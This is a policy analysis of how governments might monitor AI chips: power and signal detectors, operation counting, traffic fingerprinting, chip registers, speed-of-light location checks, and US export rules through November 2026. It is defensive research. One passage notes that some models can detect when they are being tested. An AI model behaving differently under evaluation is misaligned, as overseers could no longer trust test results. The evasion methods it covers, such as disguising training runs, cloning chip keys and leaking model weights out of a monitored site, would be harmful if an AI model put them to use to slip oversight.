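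The site meter is the least intrusive of the four, since it needs only about two readings a second and no access to individual chips. But it detects a rhythm that other repetitive computing can share. And its results come from a model of a data centre, because most measurements from real ones are proprietary.

These detectors are more useful than their worst figures suggest, because a customer who hides from them must pay for many more chip-hours. The best disguise against the site meter required 93 percent more computation to train a small model equally well. If that held for a large run, 70 million chip-hours would become about 135 million. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chip-hours.

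All four studies try to determine whether a chip was training, which is legal and expected at many sites. Detecting training is mainly useful where nobody should be training at all, or where a company has declared that it only runs finished models. Ansari expects detection to become less reliable even in these cases, since training and inference may come to look more alike and developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer.

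### How large was the run?

A regulator can rule out most customers from their bills alone. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours on H100s working at their full 16-bit speed, so nobody with fewer than about 3,200 H100s could finish one in a year. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the minimum would be about half that. The regulator needs a better measurement only for the few customers above this level, who could have done such a run but may have used their chips for something else.

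A power meter looks like a natural way to count operations, because each one uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well this would work on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. Energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. The same energy could therefore pay for very different amounts of arithmetic. They put a limit on what the meter could miss:

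missed operations ≤ (uncertainty about energy for declared work + uncertainty about overhead energy) ÷ energy per missed operation

Missed operations also have to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose its owner declares work that uses 42 percent of this, or 131 trillion a second. The energy per declared operation can be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so the power needed for exactly the same work is uncertain by 143 watts. Overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws, adds another 41 watts of uncertainty. At 0.51 picojoules each, a cautious estimate of the cheapest operation, those 184 watts would pay for about 360 trillion operations a second. The meter could miss more work than the chip's entire rated capacity in the declared format, 116 percent of it. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because simpler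 formats run faster.)

This limit is a worst case that real schedules may never reach. One schedule they constructed would hide at least 41 percent. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the agreement imposes other restrictions, the limit falls to 5.9 percent. This large improvement requires much more cooperation than a meter on a cable, and it assumes that another method has confirmed that the declared work ran.

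If the A100 figures carried over to a site with 100,000 H100s, even 5.9 percent of its capacity would be enough for 10^26 operations in about 200 days. At 41 percent, it would take 28 days. The detectors in the previous table might notice such a run, but they could not measure its size.

Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct. H100s already have counters that could do this, but Ansari points out that they are meant for finding faults and that software can access them, so an owner might be able to alter the count. A secure counter still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such features and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them, or five and a half to eight years in total.

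Even a perfect count of operations would not show which ones belong to a training run. Developers build new models from old ones, generate training data with other models and run many experiments that they later abandon. A regulator has to decide whether to include each of these, and would have to check the developer's account of them as a tax office checks deductions.

### Did the model comply?

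Some rules concern what is in a model rather than its size, such as Scher's example of an agreement that no more than 5 percent of a model's training data may be computer code. A program can separate text from code fairly easily, but it is harder to prove that the files a developer hands over are the ones it used. Scher says the existing methods for proving this need more research.

Scher's study analyses 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research but tests none of them. Inspectors might read the code for every large training run to see whether it uses a prohibited technique, or scan users' requests to a model for prohibited research. These checks assume that the owner has declared its chips and cooperates, and that inspectors have already located nearly all the world's AI chips. Inspectors could also test finished models, but a good score on a safety test doesn't establish an upper limit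 on what a model can do, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

A chip could also produce a signed statement about what it ran, using a sealed area of the kind Ansari describes. This might let a developer prove that it ran a safety test without revealing the model. The versions in Ansari's survey did not yet work across many chips at once, which frontier training requires.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on the outside connection computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the verifier, while the operator stores the traffic. The verifier can later pick a hash and demand the matching data, and the operator can't substitute different data because the hash would no longer match. A separate secure facility then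 repeats the computation to check whether the declared work produced that output.

The verifier needn't check everything. If the operator has misreported a share *p* of its records, a random sample of *k* records will include at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Denmark's random tax audits use the same principle. But if only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding one, and, as with leaked chips, a single missed record might be the one that mattered.

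Cankaya and colleagues designed the device and simulated part of it in software, which ran about 2,500 times slower than a typical data centre link. They assume that guards and inspectors block every other route out of the building. Even then, they estimate that at a site with 200,000 chips, hidden information could leave at up to 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They suggest ways to reduce this but have not tested them on a real cluster. The device would establish that the declared work produced the recorded output, but somebody would still have to judge whether that work was legal.

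### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have good reason to object to such monitoring. A cloud provider that inspects a customer's work may be inspecting a competitor's, as Google would be with Anthropic's. A rival could infer from chip-hours alone that a large training run is under way. But the provider already has the record of chip-hours and could send it to the regulator without learning anything new. No provider would need to see another's figures.

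Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the sensors record power, temperature and similar quantities, never the model or the data. That description is fair for slow readings, but faster ones can expose more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its internal numbers and even the text that users had typed. An inspector could therefore use a probe for industrial espionage.

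Inspectors can reduce that risk by collecting less data. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their classifier worked almost as well when they cut the rate by a factor of 256. A treaty could limit how fast a probe reads and require it to report only whether the work looked like training. The developer would then want to inspect the probe, and the inspector would want to be sure the developer hadn't altered it. Cankaya and colleagues address a similar problem by splitting the optical signal so that each side can see what the other receives.

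Rules about content leave much less room for such compromises. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and report only its findings, so that no human inspector reads the code. The inspectors would still have to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI, and both are hard to establish from outside. American law may also protect such content more strongly than usage figures.

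Governments could also misuse the data they collect. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research, which no technical design can rule out. This risk is a stronger objection to reading users' requests than to collecting billing records. A regulator that wants only to know who could have trained a frontier model can learn most of what it needs from chip-hours and customers' identities, and it would need a specific reason to ask for more.

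### Chips outside the system

Every method so far starts with a chip that somebody has declared or rented out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) divides enforcement of an international agreement into keeping control of monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. It is also an analysis without a test, and it leaves out legal and political obstacles. It expects a combination of inspectors, cameras, outside sensors and checks on declared work to be enough at monitored sites, because inspectors could cut the power if all else failed. This is a modest standard for monitoring, since inspectors can cut the power without observing how the chips are used, just as a tax office can close a shop without knowing its income.

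Engineering studies give much less confidence that hidden sites can be found. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site of that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, the sites that matter get smaller and harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

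Some research is already too small to appear in a register of large customers. Scher cites an estimate that about half the new techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that governments that come to distrust the monitoring of declared chips might demand to see everything that runs on a rival's chips, or insist that the rival switch them off and let inspectors confirm it. Spreading training over several sites could weaken monitoring further. Barnett thinks that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, because so few factories make chips. An inspector has to know that a chip exists before checking what it does, so usage monitoring depends on the records that chokepoint controls produce.

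## Stock calculations: why chips are not used up like imports

One check at entry is enough for most imports, even durable ones. A loom may run for thirty years after it clears customs, but the state that taxed it doesn't need to know who uses it or what they weave. An AI chip also lasts for years, but its owner can switch it from running a chatbot to training a new model.

Sales records describe the flow of new chips, while the risk depends on the stock, meaning all the chips that still work:

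chips next year = surviving chips + new chips

A rule on sales reaches only the new chips.

### How quickly a rule on sales reaches the stock

Suppose a government starts to register every new chip and leaves existing ones alone. How soon the register covers most of the stock depends mainly on how fast sales grow. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that quarterly additions of computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate and no chip ever wore out, the stock would also grow 2.5-fold a year. After *n* years the register would cover

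1 − 1/2.5^*n*

of the world's AI computing power. The table compares that case with slower growth and with chips that wear out.

| Growth in sales | Working life | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | unlimited | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 5 years | 61% | 85% | 95% |
| 1.5-fold a year | unlimited | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| none | 5 years | 20% | 40% | 60% |

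According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which means that chips less than a year old supplied about 62 percent of the total. This is consistent with the top row, but it is only a partial check because both figures draw on Epoch's sales data.

Growth may not stay this fast. It has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, a new rule will take three years to cover 70 percent of the stock.

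These are shares of computing power. The number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is faster. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent in units but doubled in computing power. A register could therefore cover most of the world's computing power while still omitting most of the chips.

The percentages may also make the rule look stronger than it is, because the old chips remain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of over 15 million in January, and later estimates imply about 20 million at the end of 2025. If a rule had started then and the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the exempt chips would be 6 percent of the stock by the end of 2028. They would still amount to 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for almost 700 simultaneous 100-day training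 runs of 10^26 operations each. Covering the other 94 percent could satisfy a government that wants to know who has most of the world's computing power, but it would hardly help one that wants to prevent any unregistered run of that size.

For the same reason, starting the rule a year later would increase the exempt stock from 20 million to 50 million, although coverage would follow the same path.

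### How long chips last

There is little evidence on how long AI chips last. Epoch AI's methodology for its sales data says it can ignore chips sold before 2022 because a typical lifespan is "likely between 3-6 years", which is an analyst's judgement rather than a measured failure rate. The range matters most when sales are flat. In that case, three years after a rule on new sales takes effect, it would cover the whole stock if chips last three years but only half of it if they last six.

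When sales are growing quickly, most of the exempt chips are young. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and chips last five years, about 61 percent of the exempt computing power is less than a year old when the rule starts. About 85 percent of the exempt computing power still works three years later, and 61 percent four years later. Fast growth therefore makes the exempt stock a smaller share of the total but longer-lasting.

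If the computing power needed to train a given model also halves every year, as in the earlier example, the exempt chips that survive after four years could train almost ten times as many such models as the whole exempt stock could at the start (0.61 × 16 ≈ 9.8). After five years, all the exempt chips would have worn out.

Even that may be optimistic, because owners often retire machines that still work. Specifications in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) imply that Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, needs almost three times as much electricity per operation as the B200 of 2024. A cloud provider that can't get a bigger power connection therefore has good reason to replace its A100s, but those chips would still be useful to a developer who can't legally buy B200s. A run of 10^26 operations at 40 percent of the chips' rated speed would use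 about 89 million kilowatt-hours on A100s and 31 million on B200s, not counting cooling. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, using A100s would add about $6 million to the electricity bill. Renting H100s for the same run would cost about $140 million, so the extra electricity cost is unlikely to put off a buyer who has no alternative.

The run would also take about 93,000 A100s to finish in 100 days, and connecting that many would be hard. Old chips are more attractive for jobs that can be split up, such as running a trained model for many users. Either way, a chip that leaves an American data centre may be usable somewhere else for several more years, and no sale of a new chip will draw attention to it.

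### The same chips, different training runs

Even a perfect count of the stock leaves open how much computing its owners do. The amount depends on four things:

FLOP = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second at its rated maximum, and utilisation is the share of this maximum that the developer gets in practice. At 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilisation,

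10,000 chips for 90 days ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

2,500 chips for 360 days ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

A rule that applied to clusters of more than 5,000 chips would cover only the larger one, although both could train the same model. The developer with fewer chips would need nine more months, which matters a great deal in a commercial race and perhaps very little to someone who only needs to reach a certain capability.

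Over a five-year life, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could do about 6 × 10^26 operations, enough for six consecutive runs of 10^26 operations, each taking a little under ten months. Officials who approved the sale would have checked the buyer once, before the first run, and the sixth might belong to a tenant that didn't exist when they checked.

Chips can also sit unused. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Sales figures include these chips, but their utilisation is zero until someone installs them.

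So an official who knows the number and type of a company's chips knows two of the four terms, and must get the other two from bills, sensors or the company itself.

### Taxes on things that stay

Tariffs are a poor guide to governing a stock, but states also tax land and vehicles, and they do that year after year.

Land is the easier of the two to tax, because it can't move and the tax office can seize it if the owner doesn't pay. A large data centre is a bit like land, but the servers inside are more like cars, which owners can drive away, sell or take apart.

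Britain's vehicle tax gives sellers a reason to keep the register accurate. A seller remains responsible for the tax until they tell the licensing agency about the sale, and only then gets a refund for the unused months. Owners also have to declare when they take a car off the road, and scrapyards issue certificates for the cars they destroy. Most cars also need a yearly roadworthiness test, at which the garage records the mileage. This is a crude form of usage monitoring, since it shows how far a car has travelled but not where it went or why.

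A chip register could copy most of this. It would need to record when chips are scrapped as well as when they are sold, because the easiest way for a smuggler to explain missing servers is to claim that they broke and were scrapped. Because chips last anywhere from three to six years, an inspector can't easily tell whether an owner who reports that a quarter of its chips have failed is lying.

A refundable deposit could give owners a reason to report. Suppose a chip costs $25,000 and sells for 50 percent more on the black market, the lower end of Epoch AI's range. The deposit would have to be about $12,500 to cancel the smuggler's gain. If the owner gets back $2,500 at the end of each year in which the chip is still in place, an honest buyer who borrows at 5 percent loses about $1,900 in interest over five years, or 7.5 percent of the chip's price. On an order of 100,000 chips, that comes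 to about $190 million. The deposit also shrinks every year, so it would deter the resale of old chips only if the black-market premium fell at least as fast.

The comparison with cars fails for chips in other countries. Police can stop an untaxed car because it is on their own roads. An American agency can't seize chips from a data centre in Malaysia, so it has to rely on the local government or threaten to withhold future chips.

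### Registers and inspections

Registering the old stock is more feasible than the coverage table suggests, because ownership is concentrated. The five largest American owners had 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they all handed over their inventories, a register would start at 71 percent coverage before any new sales. But these companies are also the least likely to smuggle chips, so a register would be most useful for the remaining 29 percent, where it would also be hardest to compile.

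Some old chips could enter the register when they change hands. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the US bill that covers products "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". Read literally, that wording would cover an old server when its owner resells it abroad, but probably not one that stays in the same rack while its owner rents it to somebody new.

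A register also makes inspections cheaper, because inspectors can check a random sample of serial numbers. Nvidia could not find about 37 percent of the chips that the cloud provider Megaspeed had imported. If an auditor had picked ten serial numbers at random from a complete list of those imports, the sample would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.63^10). The auditor would still have had to find out whether the chip was in China or had simply not been unpacked.

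This works best if the visit is a surprise. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections and doesn't require random ones, so owners could prepare for them. The objection is sound, although serial numbers also help a little here. An owner with a month's notice could borrow similar servers from a neighbour, but it would have to bring back the original ones to pass a serial number check.

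Few officials are available to make these visits. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers on-site inspections effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would save them for high-risk exports. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS, the export control agency, in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. Video tours are cheaper, but an owner could stage one or fake it with AI.

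Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers of certain goods should have to hire private auditors, whom BIS would accredit and oversee. The estimated cost of compliance is negligible for goods as expensive as AI chips. Auditors would be more independent than Nvidia, which did its own counting at Megaspeed. But if importers choose and pay their auditors, they will prefer lenient ones, a familiar problem in financial auditing. BIS would have to check some of the auditors' work, and no accreditation system exists yet.

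### Checking location by signal

Location verification would let the chip report in by itself. The most promising version depends on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so

greatest possible distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

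If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The chip's owner can add delay but can't speed up light, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

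*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million, about the price of 40 H100s, to set up and run for several years. Paying investigators to follow up failed checks would presumably cost much more.

The most thorough comparison with the alternatives is an October 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise told Tavenner that they assessed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. A good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough.

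They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods with the number of diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario. This is a strong result about relative cost, and it makes sense because sending a message costs far less than flying an inspector to Kuala Lumpur. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so their number is not evidence that signal timing would work against real smugglers. Feldgoise described the method's limitations as serious and said it was unknowable how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET wants to keep inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

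Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that signal timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That can't separate neighbouring data centres but is normally enough to tell Malaysia from China. The secret key is a bigger weakness, because someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, leave a device in Malaysia that answers location checks with it, and ship the chip to China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences, which should be harder to copy. They re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, though only in small-scale tests.

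Location checks also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar points out, and the Megaspeed case suggests that many chips could spend a long time there. If every chip that stops responding triggers an alert, investigators will spend much of their time on chips in broken servers or unopened boxes.

Whether chip makers could do all this has been as much a political argument as a technical one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's staff told him they could meet the requirements of his Chip Security Act. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called those requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster's word alone is weak evidence because he sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, but Nvidia has since promised to require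 something similar.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The tool therefore covers roughly 1.5 percent of those 7 million chips, and a smaller share of the total once later sales are included.

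According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports that Nvidia supports only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Unless that changes, the 4 million older Hopper chips will stay outside the system for as long as they last. They make up more than half of the 7 million chips and a little over a third of the total computing power. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia was still selling Hoppers in late 2025, so if they last three to six years, the final ones may stop working between 2028 and 2031.

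A chip in a permitted place can also have a forbidden user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale, which looks doubtful given the cost estimates and Nvidia's own tool. But it is right that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely.

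### Chips that no American rule can reach

So far the new chips have all come from companies that the United States or its allies can regulate. If China makes its own, the stock equation needs another term:

chips next year = surviving chips + new chips under control + new chips outside control

Chinese production is still small by world standards. Blablová and Rahman reported that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, was aiming for 400,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. If it met that target entirely with its better model, the chips would equal about 300,000 H100s. The world added roughly 12 million H100-equivalents that year, so Huawei's share would have been about 2.5 percent. According to more recent figures from Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, and Google's chip supplier shipped TPUs equal to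 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Manufacturing seems to be the main obstacle. According to reports in mid-2025, less than 50 percent of the chips from SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, worked, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC. WireScreen, a company that sells supply-chain data, puts China's share of leading-edge AI chip fabrication in 2025 at around 1 percent in its briefing *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. Some of the Chinese chips also depended on parts obtained despite the controls. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million of the processor pieces for an Ascend chip and shipped them to front companies for Huawei.

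The controls reach nearly all the world's new chips but a much smaller part of China's supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this comes from Chinese chip makers and from renting chips abroad, and the rest from legal imports and smuggling. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman, but its chief executive said in May 2025 that its share had dropped to 50 percent.

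Nobody knows how fast Chinese chip production will grow, but a hypothetical example shows how much it could matter. Suppose Chinese chips supply 3 percent of new computing power when a rule starts, and this share doubles every year while total sales grow 2.5-fold.

| Years after the rule starts | Chinese share of new computing power | Stock covered if China made no chips | Stock covered |
|---|---|---|---|
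| 1 | 6% | 60% | 56% |
| 2 | 12% | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 24% | 94% | 76% |
| 4 | 48% | 97% | 61% |

Coverage rises for three years and then falls, because fast growth dilutes registered chips as quickly as it diluted the exempt ones. The example assumes that Chinese output grows fivefold every year, which would be extraordinary. If the Chinese share stayed at 3 percent, coverage would reach about 91 percent after three years and keep rising.

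So far, though, Epoch AI has found that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power has fallen. They owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. IFP, an American think tank, argues that Chinese companies can't make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical of controls and predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented". That may be true eventually, but the production figures don't yet show large-scale circumvention.

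Selling China more American chips may not slow its own chip industry. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the American decision to allow sales of the H200 doesn't appear to have changed China's push to replace foreign chips. Consistent with this, H200s piled up in Hong Kong because Beijing was reluctant to approve large-scale imports. IFP had argued that China would create artificial demand for its own chips whatever the United States sold. A country that charges high tariffs on cloth also encourages domestic weavers, but it can tax them once they are in business, a power the United States doesn't have over Huawei.

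It can still try to control the machines that make the chips, since their supply is even more concentrated than that of the chips. But lithography machines are durable too, and the ones already in Chinese factories will go on making chips for years. The supplier keeps some influence after the sale because the machines need spare parts and maintenance.

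## The regulatory record: from controlling shipments to controlling access

The United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022 with a rule on shipments to China. Since then it has tried requiring licences worldwide and charging a duty on the chips it lets China buy. On 19 November 2026 it added a rule on who may rent a chip in another country. To apply that rule, the export control agency has to ask some of the same questions as an income tax inspector.

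### Shipments, 2022 to 2025

The rule of 7 October 2022 required sellers to have a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or computers containing them. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised it a year later.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, which exchanged data more slowly but were about as good at AI arithmetic as the A100 and H100. They stayed legal for about a year. The revision took effect on 16 November 2023 and kept the China-wide licence requirement, as the National Law Review reports, but it no longer used connection speed as a test. The main test became total processing performance, or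 TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit was 4,800, just below the A100's TPP. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, and the United States didn't restrict it until April 2025.

A seller who knows the threshold can design a product that falls just below it, as Nvidia did, without smuggling anything. British mills did something similar when they made rolled iron bars look like hammered ones, although Nvidia's chips really did differ from the restricted ones.

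Rules about China also did little to stop companies elsewhere from buying chips and passing them on. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. Close allies could buy freely. Most other countries were each capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, so it covered some of what the chips had been used to make. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries that accept security conditions access to large clusters.

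Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it took another 18 months to remove it formally. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that some parts of the rule had restated older guidance, and that in the meantime it was unclear whether those parts still applied. Nobody enforced the caps, so the episode is no evidence about whether counting chips country by country works, though it does suggest that a chokepoint control can fail politically before anyone tests it.

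### Letting China buy, and taxing the sale

Until January 2026, BIS by default refused licences to sell advanced chips to China. The United States then loosened this rule, and BIS now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed (Federal Register, 2026). These include the H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 but has more memory.

The conditions are unusually detailed for a customs-style rule. The exporter has to certify that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and its total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment, inside the United States, to confirm that the chips match the application. The buyer has to check its own customers. Although the rule governs shipments, the application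 also has to list remote users in China and seven other places.

The volume cap shows that the government was trying to protect an American lead, because it limits Nvidia's sales to China relative to its US sales and sets no fixed limit on China's computing power. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to sell 500,000 to China, enough for 17 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 operations.

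BIS expected about 100 extra licence applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems too short for a form that has to account for global chip production.

On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, President Trump ordered a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips entering the United States, including the H200. Chips for American data centres were exempt. Trump had said in December that the government would take a quarter of the value of H200 sales to China, but the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. An import duty avoids that problem if the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The licensing rule makes them do so, because the laboratory test has to take place there and BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for chips shipped to China from any other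 country. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so sending them through the United States has no obvious commercial purpose.

This is the closest that chip policy has come to the tariffs of a weak state. Officials can count the chips, test them and collect money at the same stop at the border. If an H200 has a declared value of $25,000, the duty is $6,250. If the government had collected that on all 600,000 H200s that Reuters found in storage in Hong Kong, it would have raised $3.75 billion, about eight times the budget requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027.

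The duty might even reduce smuggling. A legal buyer pays 1.25 times the manufacturer's price, while smuggled chips may cost 1.5 to 2 times that price. But the duty could have this effect only for models that the United States allows China to buy, and smugglers also sell the newer Blackwell chips.

Raising revenue conflicts with controlling the trade, however. A duty high enough to stop the trade raises no money, and a government that comes to rely on the revenue has a reason to approve more sales. American tariffs had a similar double purpose in the nineteenth century. The revenue doesn't automatically go to BIS, so the duty won't pay for more inspectors unless Congress decides it should.

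### The rule of November 2026

By 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to own a restricted chip anywhere in the world, but it could rent access to one in a Malaysian data centre without a licence. This gap came from BIS opinions that predate the modern AI industry. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

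The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Its main purpose is to cover Chinese customers of data centres outside the embargoed countries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) misses this and describes the rule as covering data centres in those countries.

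Four features extend the rule beyond the original sale.

A change in who uses the chips can require an American licence even if no chip moves. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips for a Japanese customer, who leaves two years later. The company then needs a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Whoever owns or operates the data centre at the time must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

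A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it must stop serving them or "face future export restrictions". That threat should be effective against a cloud provider that plans to grow but fairly weak against one that already has all the chips it wants.

The rule adds up the capacity of sites that share resources and balance work between them as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer over several connected buildings.

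American export rules often exempt a foreign product that contains only a small share of American parts. This exemption doesn't apply to the controlled AI chips, so they remain controlled even when assembled into a foreign server.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement applies whoever the final user is, but companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in certain countries, to make it harder for a Chinese company to have its own chips made abroad.

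BIS justifies this as treating remote access the same way as physical shipment. The rule lists some of the government's fears, including better weapons, cyber-espionage and automated disinformation. The reasoning seems consistent, because if it is dangerous for a company to own 10,000 chips, it is probably also dangerous for the company to rent them.

### What does a data centre know?

The rule depends on the word "knowledge", which in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge from a person's deliberate failure to find out. If they couldn't, the rule would reward sellers for asking no questions. Sellers and data centres also have to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them.

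This makes the cloud provider responsible for policing its customers, much as withholding makes an employer responsible for collecting tax. But the comparison is weaker here than it was for billing records, because a provider and its customer may disagree about the size of a bill, while both have an interest in hiding that the customer's parent company is in Shanghai. A provider that overlooks a customer's real owner loses nothing unless somebody finds out.

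Suppose the customer is a new company in Singapore with a local director, and its money comes from a fund in a third country. The provider's meters record exactly how many chips the company uses, but not who controls it. To find that out, a regulator would need company registers and bank records, the same sources a tax investigator uses.

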